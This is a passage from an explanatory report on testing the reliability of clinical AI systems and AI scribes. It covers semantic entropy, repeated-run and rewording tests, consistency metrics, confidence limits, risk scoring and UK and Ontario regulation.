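| Penny-Dimri and colleagues | Over 1,600 | GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Testoni and Calixto | 1,810 | DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.84 | 0.69 |
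| Testoni and Calixto | 1,810 | s1.1-32B | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Fazla and colleagues | 1,680 | 12 image-reading models | 0.51–0.66 | 0.49–0.72 |

Semantic entropy did well on the text questions but poorly on the image questions, where the models answered only 34–47% correctly. On the image questions, the probability of the chosen option, which needs only one run, was among the best scores for 11 of the 12 models. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports an AUROC of 0.87 for a similar score with GPT-4o on medical licensing questions. Such scores work for multiple-choice questions because one token, such as "C", contains the whole answer, but no single token does that in a clinical note.

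Testoni and Calixto also tried a low-compute method for reasoning models. It counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in the model's written reasoning. A simple formula fitted to these counts reached 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for s1.1-32B from a single run, but fitting it required a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

Grouping answers by meaning is difficult in medicine. In Penny-Dimri and colleagues' study, three specialists checked 105 questions and found the grouping entirely correct for only 30%. Semantic entropy nevertheless reached an AUROC of 0.97 on these questions when the specialists decided which answers were right. That figure needs caution because, on questions where all ten answers formed one group, the specialists marked 90% of the largest groups' answers correct, but 57% of the answers with the highest average token probability. The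 two percentages should have been close, since all ten answers supposedly meant the same thing.

### What a filter gains and costs

A developer can use semantic entropy to make a system withhold its less reliable answers. In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 706 questions about radiology images, 15 times each. GPT-4o got 51.7% right across all the questions. After they removed every question with a base-10 entropy above 0.3, it got 76.3% of the remaining 334 right. This filter would also have removed the ibuprofen question, which scored 0.35.

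Much of the improvement came from removing the hardest kinds of question. The filter kept 114 of the 125 questions about the type of scan, which GPT-4o usually answered correctly, but only 11 of the 125 about what was abnormal. If GPT-4o's accuracy on each kind of question had stayed the same, the change in the mix would have raised its overall score to about 69%, which accounts for about 18 of the 25 percentage points. GPT-4o correctly answered four of the 11 remaining questions about abnormalities, the kind that matters most to a radiologist.

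GPT-4.1 did even worse on abnormalities. It got 12.8% right before filtering and 9.7% of the 31 remaining questions right afterwards.

Generating and comparing 15 answers to a question with GPT-4o cost about $0.72 and took about six seconds. Generating the answers cost $0.11, and the other $0.61 paid for checking whether each answer entailed each of the others, which takes 210 comparisons (15 × 14). A note with 30 claims could need a similar process for every claim. Farquhar and colleagues use fewer comparisons by checking each answer against only one member of each existing group.

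Researchers have found ways to reduce the computing these comparisons need. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a statistical estimate that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. *SEReDeEP* (2025) uses small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal calculations. They need about a hundredth of the computing and lose about 10% of the precision, but only developers with access to those calculations can use them.

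### Errors that repeat and differences that don't matter

Comparing answers can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this with general science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. For the four models they tested, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones.

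The second range is no better than guessing, and often worse, largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. Such an error has an entropy of about zero, while the model's correct answers sometimes vary and so look less reliable than the error.

Semantic entropy may catch a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes. Among nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. These models date from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

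Medical tests show the same weakness. In Penny-Dimri and colleagues' study, specialists judged the answer wrong on about one in ten of the questions where all ten answers agreed. Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct". The models' accuracy fell sharply but their uncertainty scores barely changed, so a doctor relying on those scores would have had no warning that the right diagnosis was missing from the list.

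A second model may help detect self-consistent errors, because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained one classifier on the internal calculations of the model that wrote the answer, and another on the internal calculations of a second model as it read the answer. On types of question that weren't in the training data, adding the second classifier raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

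Harmless differences cause the opposite problem, false alarms. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a television service launched and answered "1998" in one run and "1 October 1998" in others. Their method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Clinical notes vary in similar ways, for example when one gives a drug's dose and another only its name. Looser grouping would reduce these false alarms, but it might also put "possible swelling" and "mild swelling" together.

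### Using the comparison alongside a source

Comparing drafts gives the wrong result for two claims in the knee note table, and checking the transcript corrects both. The transcript includes the 400 mg dose but nothing about allergies. When a source is available, checking each claim against it should come first, because agreement between drafts shows only that the model tends to repeat a claim.

Comparing drafts could still help when a search of a long record returns "not addressed", since the search may have missed the relevant entry. If the claim also changes from draft to draft, a reviewer has more reason to suspect that the model invented it. If the claim stays the same, a second search may be worthwhile, but the reviewer shouldn't simply accept the claim, as the allergy line shows. *SEReDeEP* combines the two kinds of evidence for systems that answer from retrieved documents.

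Comparing drafts might also help find omissions, which model judges often miss. If nine of ten other drafts mention the patient's possible swelling and the chosen note doesn't, the checker can look for it in the transcript. None of these studies tested this use, and it would miss any fact that every draft left out.

It's also unclear how many errors the comparison would find in text that a model writes from a source. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages containing the answers because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The medical exam questions also tested knowledge from training. An AI scribe has the transcript, so fewer of its errors may come from guessing and more from patterns that recur in every draft, such as filling in an allergy line.

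## Designing and reading a repeated-run test

Comparing several drafts of one text can expose some of its errors. A repeated-run test applies the same idea to a whole system by running it many times on many inputs and measuring how often the clinical content changes. The three test designs differ in what the testers change between runs.

| What changes | What a different answer shows | What identical answers leave open |
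|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The system varies by itself | Whether the answer is right |
| The wording, or a detail that shouldn't matter | The answer depends on how someone asks | Whether the system notices changes that should matter |
| The model or software version | The update may have changed the system's behaviour | Whether both versions make the same mistake |

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* quotes the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on AI medical software, which uses "repeatability" for agreement under the same conditions and "reproducibility" for agreement under "different, pre-specified conditions". Reproducibility covers both rewording and updates.

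### Why one correct answer shows little

Suppose a system has a 2% chance of failing each time it runs. Someone who tries a question once will see a correct answer 98% of the time. Over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one failure is much higher:

1 − 0.98^10 = 18.3%

This calculation assumes that every question carries the same risk. A 2% failure rate can also come from a system that always fails on the same 2% of questions:

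| | Every question fails 2% of the time | 2% of questions fail every time |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Questions answered correctly in all ten runs | 81.7% | 98% |
| Questions answered wrongly in all ten runs | Almost none | 2% |
| Does asking again help? | Usually | Never |

Two systems can get the same score on a test with one run per question even if one always fails the same questions and the other's failures are scattered. One run of each question is enough to find the failures in the first system. In the second, a question that passes in one run can fail in the next, and a clinician who repeats it may get a contradictory answer.

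Ten correct runs don't prove that a question is safe either. If 26% of answers to it were wrong, all ten runs would still be correct about one time in 20.

### Repeating the identical input

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested how much current commercial models vary. The study used seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two online services, for a total of 14 deployments. Each model assessed whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a regulatory requirement, a task much like checking a claim against a source. It chose "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", gave a reason and quoted its evidence. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times on each of two consecutive days, using the most repeatable sampling settings that each service accepted.

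Twelve of the 14 deployments changed their label for at least one prompt. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was asked whether a study had used at least two meters and taken at least ten measurements with each at every glucose level. Given the same request five times on the same day, it answered "Cannot determine" three times, "Satisfied" once and "Not satisfied" once. The two opposite answers cited different studies in the same document.

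When Suzuki set reasoning to its lowest level, label changes became more common in seven of the eight deployments that allowed this. By contrast, Gemma 4 31B, an open model, gave 700 identical outputs over two days on a server using batch-invariant routines, which keep the order of addition fixed. With those routines off and eight requests arriving at a time, its label changed on five of the 70 prompts. Suzuki did not measure accuracy.

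Older clinical studies report very different levels of consistency. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of models that advise on cancer treatment, describes a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent when researchers repeated the query. In a study of head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. The models and cases differed, and the definition of "consistent" may have differed too. For example, if two answers both recommend chemotherapy but name different drugs, one study might count them as consistent and another might not.

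### Changing the wording

A rewording test is only fair if the new wording keeps the clinical meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, checked this in two stages. They had a model rewrite 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways each, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They kept a rewording only if at least two of three entailment models found that the original and the new version entailed each other. Two model judges and a clinician then reviewed the rewordings that passed, which left 1,761 of the 2,000.

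The researchers gave these questions to 16 small open models. They took each answer directly from the model's token probabilities, with no random sampling, so they could attribute a changed answer to the wording rather than to chance. Depending on the model and question set, the answer changed on 7–17% of rewordings. On 15–37% of questions, the model answered at least one version correctly and at least one incorrectly. The second range is higher because each question had about nine rewordings, and one switch between right and wrong was enough for the question to count.

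A low figure on this measure isn't necessarily good, because a model that gets few questions right has few correct answers to lose. The lowest figure, 15%, belonged to a model that got only 29% of the original questions in that set right, when guessing among five options would get 20%. The highest, 37%, belonged to the most accurate model on the same questions, which got 72% right. Testers therefore need to report accuracy alongside stability.

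Reframing the question and switching to everyday language caused the most changes, while expanding or shortening abbreviations caused few. In one example from *PSF-Med* (2026), a small model that reads chest X-rays answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" but no when asked whether there was "radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung" in the same image.

That pair also shows why the rewordings need checking. A pneumothorax, commonly called a "collapsed lung", is air between the lung and the chest wall. But another example in the same paper uses "lung collapse" as a rewording of atelectasis, a different condition in which part of the lung loses its air. A model that answered these questions differently might have been responding to a real ambiguity.

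If a system's answers can change even when the wording doesn't, testers also need to measure how often that happens. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) ran each version of an ethical dilemma ten times. Answers departed from the model's usual choice in 3% of repeats with identical wording and in under 9% with paraphrases. The paper reports no statistically significant difference, though that doesn't prove the rates are equal. Without the 3% baseline, a reader might have attributed all of the changes seen with paraphrases to the wording.

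The same study included a version that reversed what the patient wanted. Every rewording test needs some changes like this that should alter the answer, because otherwise a system that ignored its input and always gave the same reply would get a perfect score.

Some tests make larger changes to the input. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) used a model to play patients who forgot dates, rambled or used vague terms, such as "my chest feels heavy" instead of a textbook description of chest pain. The diagnostic accuracy of seven open models fell by 15 to 25 percentage points. The simulated patients could also withhold facts, such as how much they drank, so wording may account for only part of the fall.

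For an AI scribe, the equivalent test changes the recording. *Beyond WER* (2026) compared notes from the same consultations with and without added noise. Background speech raised the rate of negation errors from 19% to 35% or more, and the share of notes rated unsafe from 14% to at least 67%. A model judge gave these ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is large. A scribe that passed a repeatability test on clean recordings could still fail in a noisy clinic.

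### Repeating the test after an update

To test an update, developers can run a fixed set of queries on the old and new versions. One run of each isn't enough, because some answers change even between runs of the same version. Suppose two runs of the old version differ on 8% of queries. If the old and new versions differ on 9%, ordinary variation could explain nearly all of it, but if they differ on 25%, the update has probably changed how the system behaves.

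The direction of the changes also matters, because an update could correct 30 answers in 1,000 and make 30 correct ones wrong without changing the average accuracy. Clinicians who had learned to trust the answers that became wrong would be worse off, so developers should report those answers as well as the overall score.

A system can also change without an announced update, and a one-day test can miss the change. In Suzuki's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of each prompt within each of the two days. Between the days, however, its label changed on one prompt through one service and on two prompts through the other, although the model's identifier stayed the same.

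*A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which covers models that extract information from medical text, recommends running the model locally, locking its version, and logging every prompt and setting. It also cites experiments in which answers varied even when the provider's "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration in use, stayed the same.

Locking the model's version may not be enough to keep its outputs stable. Suzuki found that outputs changed with the type of chip and the server's scheduling settings. Compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, can also matter. When Alkaeed and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 8B, rewording could switch its answer between right and wrong on 20% of the questions in one set, up from 12% before compression. The test needs repeating when the hardware, hosting service or level of compression changes, even if the model's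 name stays the same.

The checker also has to stay the same across runs. Zhang and colleagues ran their test of guideline quotations three times with the same settings. GPT-5.4 mini's quotations fully supported 60.3% of its claims in the first round, 68.8% in the second and 66.7% in the third. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also had their lowest figures in the first round, though GPT-4.1 mini didn't. Chance alone would rarely produce this pattern. Something the models shared, such as the model judge, may have differed in that round.

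### The SmartGuideline tests

AutoMedica ran a repeatability test and an error count on SmartGuideline, its guideline tool, during the AI Airlock pilot in early 2025. The error count compared SmartGuideline with GPT-4o, which apparently had no access to the guideline search. UK doctors received questions based on NICE guidance or the British National Formulary (BNF), a standard reference on medicines, and used one of the two systems without knowing which. Reviewers then checked every answer by hand.

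| Version tested | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | SmartGuideline | 413 or 333 | 0 | 35 (8.5% or 10.5%) |
| Early | GPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later | GPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The two numbers in the first row come from two MHRA reports. The programme report gives 413 SmartGuideline answers and 80 from GPT-4o, or 493 in all. The workshop report gives 333 and 80, or 413 in all. The programme report may therefore have listed the combined total as SmartGuideline's own and counted the 80 GPT-4o answers twice. If so, the early version's omission rate was 10.5%, and the number of hallucinations is still zero.

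The early version of SmartGuideline handled small differences in wording poorly because of its strict safety rules. It also lacked drug information from the BNF, although many of the questions were about prescribing. Omissions were much rarer in the later version, but some still depended on the phrasing. For example, SmartGuideline answered a question about "signs that indicate need for referral for venous leg ulcer disease" but gave no response when asked for the "referral criteria" for the same disease.

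A test that only repeated the identical question could have missed this failure, because SmartGuideline would have counted as perfectly repeatable if it had declined to answer the "referral criteria" question in all ten runs.

The investigators classified GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations as 12 departures from the source material, seven factual errors and eight incorrect guideline sources, with some answers in more than one group. SmartGuideline had no hallucinations, and the difference is too large to be chance. This is good evidence that SmartGuideline hallucinated less than GPT-4o on questions of this kind, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

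For the repeatability test, AutoMedica ran 1,000 clinical queries ten times each and used software to compare the 10,000 answers:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short sequences of words that two texts share | 0.58 |
| ROUGE | Words or longer phrases that two texts share | 0.69 |
| BERT | Meaning, using embeddings | 94% |
| SBERT | Meaning of whole sentences, using embeddings | 97% |
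| "Semantic entropy" | Not defined | 7 |

Identical answers would score 1 on BLEU and ROUGE, so the wording varied, even though at least the early version always chose the most probable next word. The MHRA's conclusion that most of the variation was in phrasing rather than content may be true, but none of these measures can establish it.

### Similar text, different dose

Suppose a tool's first answer to a question is "Give oral morphine 5 mg every four hours as needed for pain. Review the patient tomorrow." The table compares this answer with three others using ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts the single words two texts share.

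| Second answer | ROUGE-1 | Clinical difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same, but with 50 mg | 0.94 | Ten times the dose |
| The same, but beginning "Do not give" | 0.94 | The opposite advice |
| "If needed for pain, morphine 5 mg by mouth every four hours. See the patient again tomorrow." | 0.73 | None |

The two dangerous changes score higher than the harmless one. BLEU has the same weakness. It gives the 5 mg and 50 mg answers a score of 0.82, well above SmartGuideline's average of 0.58.

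Embeddings handle rewording better, but they can also miss a changed number or a negation. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as very similar, so they used entailment models to check their rewordings.

Averaging can then hide the few pairs that score lower. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and one wrong answer appears in nine of them. If those nine pairs scored 95% and the other 36 scored 97%, the average would be 96.6%, which most readers would take as a sign of excellent consistency.

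What counts as a high score is also unclear. In *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), a model wrote 20 exercise plans for each of six cases, and the average similarity ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. Whether 0.88 is good depends on how similar plans for two different patients would be. Scales also differ between studies. *A statistical framework* converts similarity from a scale of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 1, so a raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.90.

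Similar scores can also come from different behaviour. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 never wrote the same plan twice, while only 27.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans were unique. Gemini's repetition is evidence of repeatability, though not of quality, because a model that repeats the same text also repeats the same clinical content. The paper instead treats the repetition as a reason to doubt Gemini's high similarity score.

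SmartGuideline's "semantic entropy" of 7 can't be the discrete measure that other studies use. For ten answers, that measure can't exceed log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits (2.3 with natural logarithms), even if all ten differ in meaning. Reaching 7 bits would take at least 128 different answers. The MHRA interprets the 7 as low word-for-word consistency, so it may measure variation in wording. Without the formula, readers can't compare it with other results.

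A better test would compare the claims that affect treatment. For each answer, testers could record the drug, the dose and frequency, whether the answer recommends the drug or advises against it, and the plan. A program could then compare these fields after converting units, so that 0.5 g matches 500 mg. Ten invented answers to the morphine question might give this result:

| Field | Ten answers | Result |
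|---|---|---|
| Drug | Morphine in all ten | Same |
| Dose | 5 mg in nine, 50 mg in one | Conflict |
| Recommended or not | Recommended in all ten | Same |
| Plan | Review tomorrow in seven, no plan in three | Missing from three |

Conflicts and missing items need separate counts, because a short answer may leave out the plan without contradicting it. The main result would be the share of queries with a conflict in any run, and a list of those conflicts. Clinicians would still have to check a sample of the extracted fields for errors.

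In Suzuki's study, when run through Anthropic's own service on the first day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its full text on all 70 prompts, the passages it cited on 23 and its label on 11. Comparing only the full text would have made every prompt look unstable, while comparing only the labels would have missed at least 12 prompts where the cited passages changed.

People can also rate consistency directly. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a 2026 study using questions about bone stress injuries, reviewers rated the consistency of five chatbots from 1 to 3. ChatGPT averaged 2.56 and Copilot 1.89. This rating allows for harmless rewording, but it doesn't show which claim changed.

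### Average and worst runs

An average over repeated runs estimates how often a clinician who asks once will get a correct answer, but it doesn't show how many of the questions can produce a wrong one.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, report both. They had five AI systems investigate hospital records and answer questions such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The systems could answer yes or no, or choose one of two labels for cases that the record couldn't settle. Each system attempted all 148 cases three times.

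| System | Average accuracy | Correct all three times | Correct at least once | Same wrong answer all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 64.2% | 82.4% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 60.8% | 82.4% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 63.5% | 80.4% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 59.5% | 79.7% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 48.0% | 72.3% | 20.9% |

The share of cases that a system got right every time was 8 to 13 percentage points below its average accuracy. When GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer three times, that answer was wrong in 30% of cases. *A statistical framework* also found no correlation between consistency and diagnostic accuracy across 912,000 generated answers to exam questions and real cases of rare disease.

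Depending on the system, 48% to 64% of wrong answers came from cases where it gave the same wrong answer in all three runs. A large share of the errors therefore varied between runs, which supports a slightly weaker conclusion than Chatrath and colleagues' that the systems are mostly "stably wrong rather than randomly wrong". The accuracy figures don't apply to ordinary records, because the test included extra cases that couldn't be settled from the record, and these were the hardest.

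When answers have scores instead of being right or wrong, testers can report the worst one. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) does this with a measure called Worst@k, using ten answers to each of 60 cases:

Worst@k = the average, over all cases, of the lowest score among k randomly chosen answers

Suppose nine answers to a case score 90 out of 100 and one scores 20. The average is 83. Worst@5 is 55, because half of all possible sets of five answers include the bad one, and Worst@10 is 20. Worst@k can only stay the same or fall as k rises, so a fair comparison needs the same number of runs for each system. The same applies to the share of cases that a system gets right every time.

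Neither figure can replace the other. A hospital choosing between two tools for routine questions might care most about the average. If one wrong dose could kill a patient, the worst answer matters more, even if it appears only once in ten runs.

### How much evidence the runs provide

SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 436 answers, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no hallucinations would be (1 − p)^436, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.7%. For a deployment in Suzuki's study that changed no labels in 70 prompts, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 4.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers or prompts gives a quick approximation of the limit.

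At a rate of 0.7%, a service that answered 1,000 questions a day would produce seven hallucinations a day. AutoMedica chose the size of its test to detect a difference from GPT-4o's expected rate of about 5%, and 436 answers per system were more than enough for that. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 answers with no hallucinations.

The 0.7% limit also assumes that the reviewers would have noticed every hallucination. If reviewers notice only half of them, the limit doubles to about 1.4%. The limit applies only to questions like those in the test, which came from the guidance that SmartGuideline searches.

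SmartGuideline's other test produced 10,000 answers, but they came from only 1,000 queries. If a query gets a correct answer once, it will probably get one again, so the second run adds less information than a new query would. A standard formula estimates how many independent tests the runs are worth, where m is the number of runs per query and r is the correlation between runs of the same query:

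Equivalent independent tests = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With ten runs per query and a correlation of 0.8, the 10,000 answers are worth 10,000 ÷ 8.2, or about 1,220 independent tests. The nine extra runs of every query add about as much information on the error rate as 220 new queries. The last column below gives the upper limit on the error rate if clinicians had checked all 10,000 answers and found no errors, which AutoMedica's test didn't involve:

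| Correlation between runs | Equivalent independent tests | Upper limit with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 1,820 | 0.16% |
| 0.7 | 1,370 | 0.22% |
| 0.8 | 1,220 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |

A correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, but high values are realistic. Chatrath and colleagues' published figures imply correlations of about 0.64 to 0.72 for their five systems. A test with no errors can't be used to estimate the correlation, because the estimate depends on whether failures recur on the same queries.

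Rewordings of one question are related in the same way. *Evaluating a Guideline-Integrated Clinical Interaction Framework Vs a Standard Large Language Model*, a study of dietary advice for kidney stones, rewrote each case in two ways that a patient might use. It combined the two results before the main analysis because they came from one case. *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* applied a standard significance test to 190 pairs of plans per case, but all 190 came from the same 20 plans, so its very small p-values overstate the evidence.

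With a fixed number of runs, testers who want to estimate a rare error rate should use as many different queries as they can. To measure repeatability, they have to run some queries more than once, but not necessarily ten times. At a correlation of 0.8, running 5,000 queries twice gives as much information as about 5,560 independent tests, more than four times as much as running 1,000 queries ten times. Testers could then run a smaller set of high-risk queries, such as those about doses, many more times to look for rare failures.

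## Deciding whether a system is dependable enough for clinical use

A test may find invented information in 1% of an AI scribe's sentences, but a hospital still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. The decision depends on how much harm the errors could do and how many of them clinicians would catch. Regulators and buyers mainly rely on risk scores, limits on error rates, checks after updates, and a requirement that a clinician approve the text.

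### Likelihood times severity

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Manufacturers can choose the scales and decide what level of risk is acceptable. A common method is to score each factor from 1 upwards and multiply the scores.

The AI Airlock pilot applied this method to its results for GPT-4o and the later version of SmartGuideline:

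| System | Error | Observed rate | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline | Hallucinations | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| SmartGuideline | Omissions | 1.1% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Hallucinations | 5.3% | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | Omissions | 0.7% | 2 | 1 |

Each system's risk score in the pilot was its highest likelihood multiplied by its highest severity. GPT-4o scored 9 (3 × 3), rated high risk, and SmartGuideline scored 2 (2 × 1), rated low risk.

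The score of 2 is probably too favorable. The testers gave SmartGuideline's hallucinations the lowest severity rating because they found none, but severity should describe how bad an error would be if it happened. An invented dose from SmartGuideline would be as dangerous as the same dose from GPT-4o.

The pilot also gave omissions the lowest severity, on the grounds that a missing answer gives the clinician nothing to act on. But participants in the MHRA's workshop thought omissions could do as much harm as hallucinations. Both views can be right, depending on what the clinician sees. A doctor who gets a blank screen will probably look up the guideline, but one who reads that the tool has no information on referral criteria may conclude that none exist. The pilot counted both cases as omissions.

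The next table shows how the totals change if both systems get the same, higher severity for an error:

| Change to the scoring | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 9 |
| Hallucinations have a severity of 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Omissions have a severity of 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Omissions have a severity of 4 | 8 | 12 |

GPT-4o has the higher score in every row, so the comparison between the two systems is reliable. The "low risk" label for SmartGuideline is much less reliable.

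The pilot also based likelihood on how often errors occurred, whereas the standard is concerned with how often harm occurs:

Chance of harm = chance of an error × chance that the clinician misses it × chance that a missed error causes harm

Workshop participants pointed out that current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect hallucinations. A wrong drug name that any doctor would notice and a plausible wrong dose could therefore get the same likelihood score, even though the wrong dose is more likely to reach the patient.

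Multiplying frequency by severity can also hide differences between errors. On five-point scales, a trivial error in nearly every note (5 × 1) gets the same score as a very rare but fatal one (1 × 5). A hospital should look at frequency and severity separately before it relies on their product.

Some participants wanted to sort uses by risk before anyone scored a product. They proposed "no-go areas", where a model should never work without human oversight, and "safe zones", such as administrative support. Clinical documentation and summarisation would fall between the two, in "caution zones" that need close supervision.

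### Setting a limit before the test

A measured error rate affects a purchase only if the buyer has decided what rate would rule a product out. Ontario's government approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes for doctors to buy from. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators noticed incorrect, invented or missing information in notes from most of these scribes during selection.

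Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that all 20 AI scribes tested on two simulated consultations had some problem. Nine hallucinated, 12 recorded information incorrectly and 17 missed key details.

Two consultations are far too few to estimate a scribe's error rate. A scribe that made a serious error in one note in ten would still produce two notes without one 81% of the time. The poor results may also reflect two difficult conversations or evaluators who counted small mistakes. But the evaluators had seen warning signs, and it would have been sensible to test the scribes on more consultations before approving them.

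The Auditor General recommended giving more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy in future purchases, with a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, rejected the change in weights but agreed to set minimum scores. It gave security and privacy as the reason for these minimums and didn't mention accuracy, so an AI scribe that writes poor notes might still pass. The agency also agreed to consider live demonstrations.

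Participants in the MHRA's workshop suggested setting a maximum hallucination rate before a product is approved and monitoring the rate afterwards, but they did not propose a figure. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) records that some members of its expert committee thought automated transcription should make fewer than one error in 100, though clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription.

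A limit of "one in 100" needs a unit, since 1% of sentences is very different from 1% of notes. It also needs to specify how severe the errors are, because one wrong allergy in 100 notes matters more than one wrong date. The committee discussed combining frequency with severity for this reason. The MHRA warns that a statistically significant change in performance may not be clinically important. In a large enough test, a rise in minor errors from 2.0% to 2.2% could be statistically significant without affecting any patient's care.

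Suppose a hospital decides that fewer than 1% of draft notes may contain a major error, and wants 95% confidence that a scribe meets this limit. The number of notes it has to check depends on how many errors it will allow in the test. The last column shows how often a good scribe, with a true rate of 0.2%, would pass:

| Major errors allowed | Notes to check | Chance that the good scribe passes |
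|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 98% |

The smallest test requires reviewing the fewest notes, but it would reject the good scribe almost half the time. The hospital has to choose a row before it sees the results. If it planned to check 299 notes, found two errors and accepted the scribe anyway, the scribe's true error rate could be about 2.1%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that reviewers notice all of them.

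### Which scribes are medical devices

A manufacturer's legal duties depend on whether its product is a medical device. For Great Britain, the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, explains how to decide. The test is the product's intended purpose, as shown by its labelling, instructions and advertising. The guidance gives nine examples, including these:

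| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to check | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named during the consultation | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record for a clinician to edit | No |
| Summarises a consultation, but the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Offers suggested diagnoses as optional "insights", with a disclaimer | Yes |
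| Saves notes without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

US law makes a similar distinction for software that advises clinicians. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some of this software from the definition of a medical device, provided that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The first and fourth products in the table can be identical. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that similar technologies could face different rules because of how companies market them. The college, a professional body for doctors, also argues that a summary is more than a record, because the model decides what is important enough to include. By contrast, *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), from the trade association techUK, welcomes the guidance's clarity.

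The college's point about summaries is strong. If a scribe leaves the possible swelling out of the knee note, the omission amounts to a judgement that the swelling doesn't matter, and a colleague who reads the note may act on that judgement. But the MHRA has to apply the existing legal definition, which depends on what the manufacturer intends.

A scribe's output can also go beyond the product's purpose by accident, for example by moving from documentation into decision support. Tortus, whose researchers ran the 450-note study by Asgari and colleagues, tested its scribe in Phase 2 of the Airlock. Without active safeguards, about 39% of notes from real use showed signs of such content, compared with 20% when safeguards were active. Under the July guidance, unintended output of this kind doesn't by itself make a scribe a medical device, but the MHRA expects manufacturers to design products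 that stay within their purpose. It ranks warnings to users as the weakest way to reduce risk.

Device status would not guarantee a low error rate. Tortus had declared its scribe a Class I device, the lowest-risk class. Members of the Airlock's expert committee noted that nobody verifies the stated purpose of Class I products when they enter the market. The main difference is that manufacturers of medical devices must monitor their products once they are in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* confirms that the monitoring duty doesn't apply to products that aren't devices.

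### Who has to supply the error rates

Safety requirements for digital products in the English health service apply whether or not a scribe is a medical device. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* divides the work between suppliers, hospitals or practices, and the people who use the scribe:

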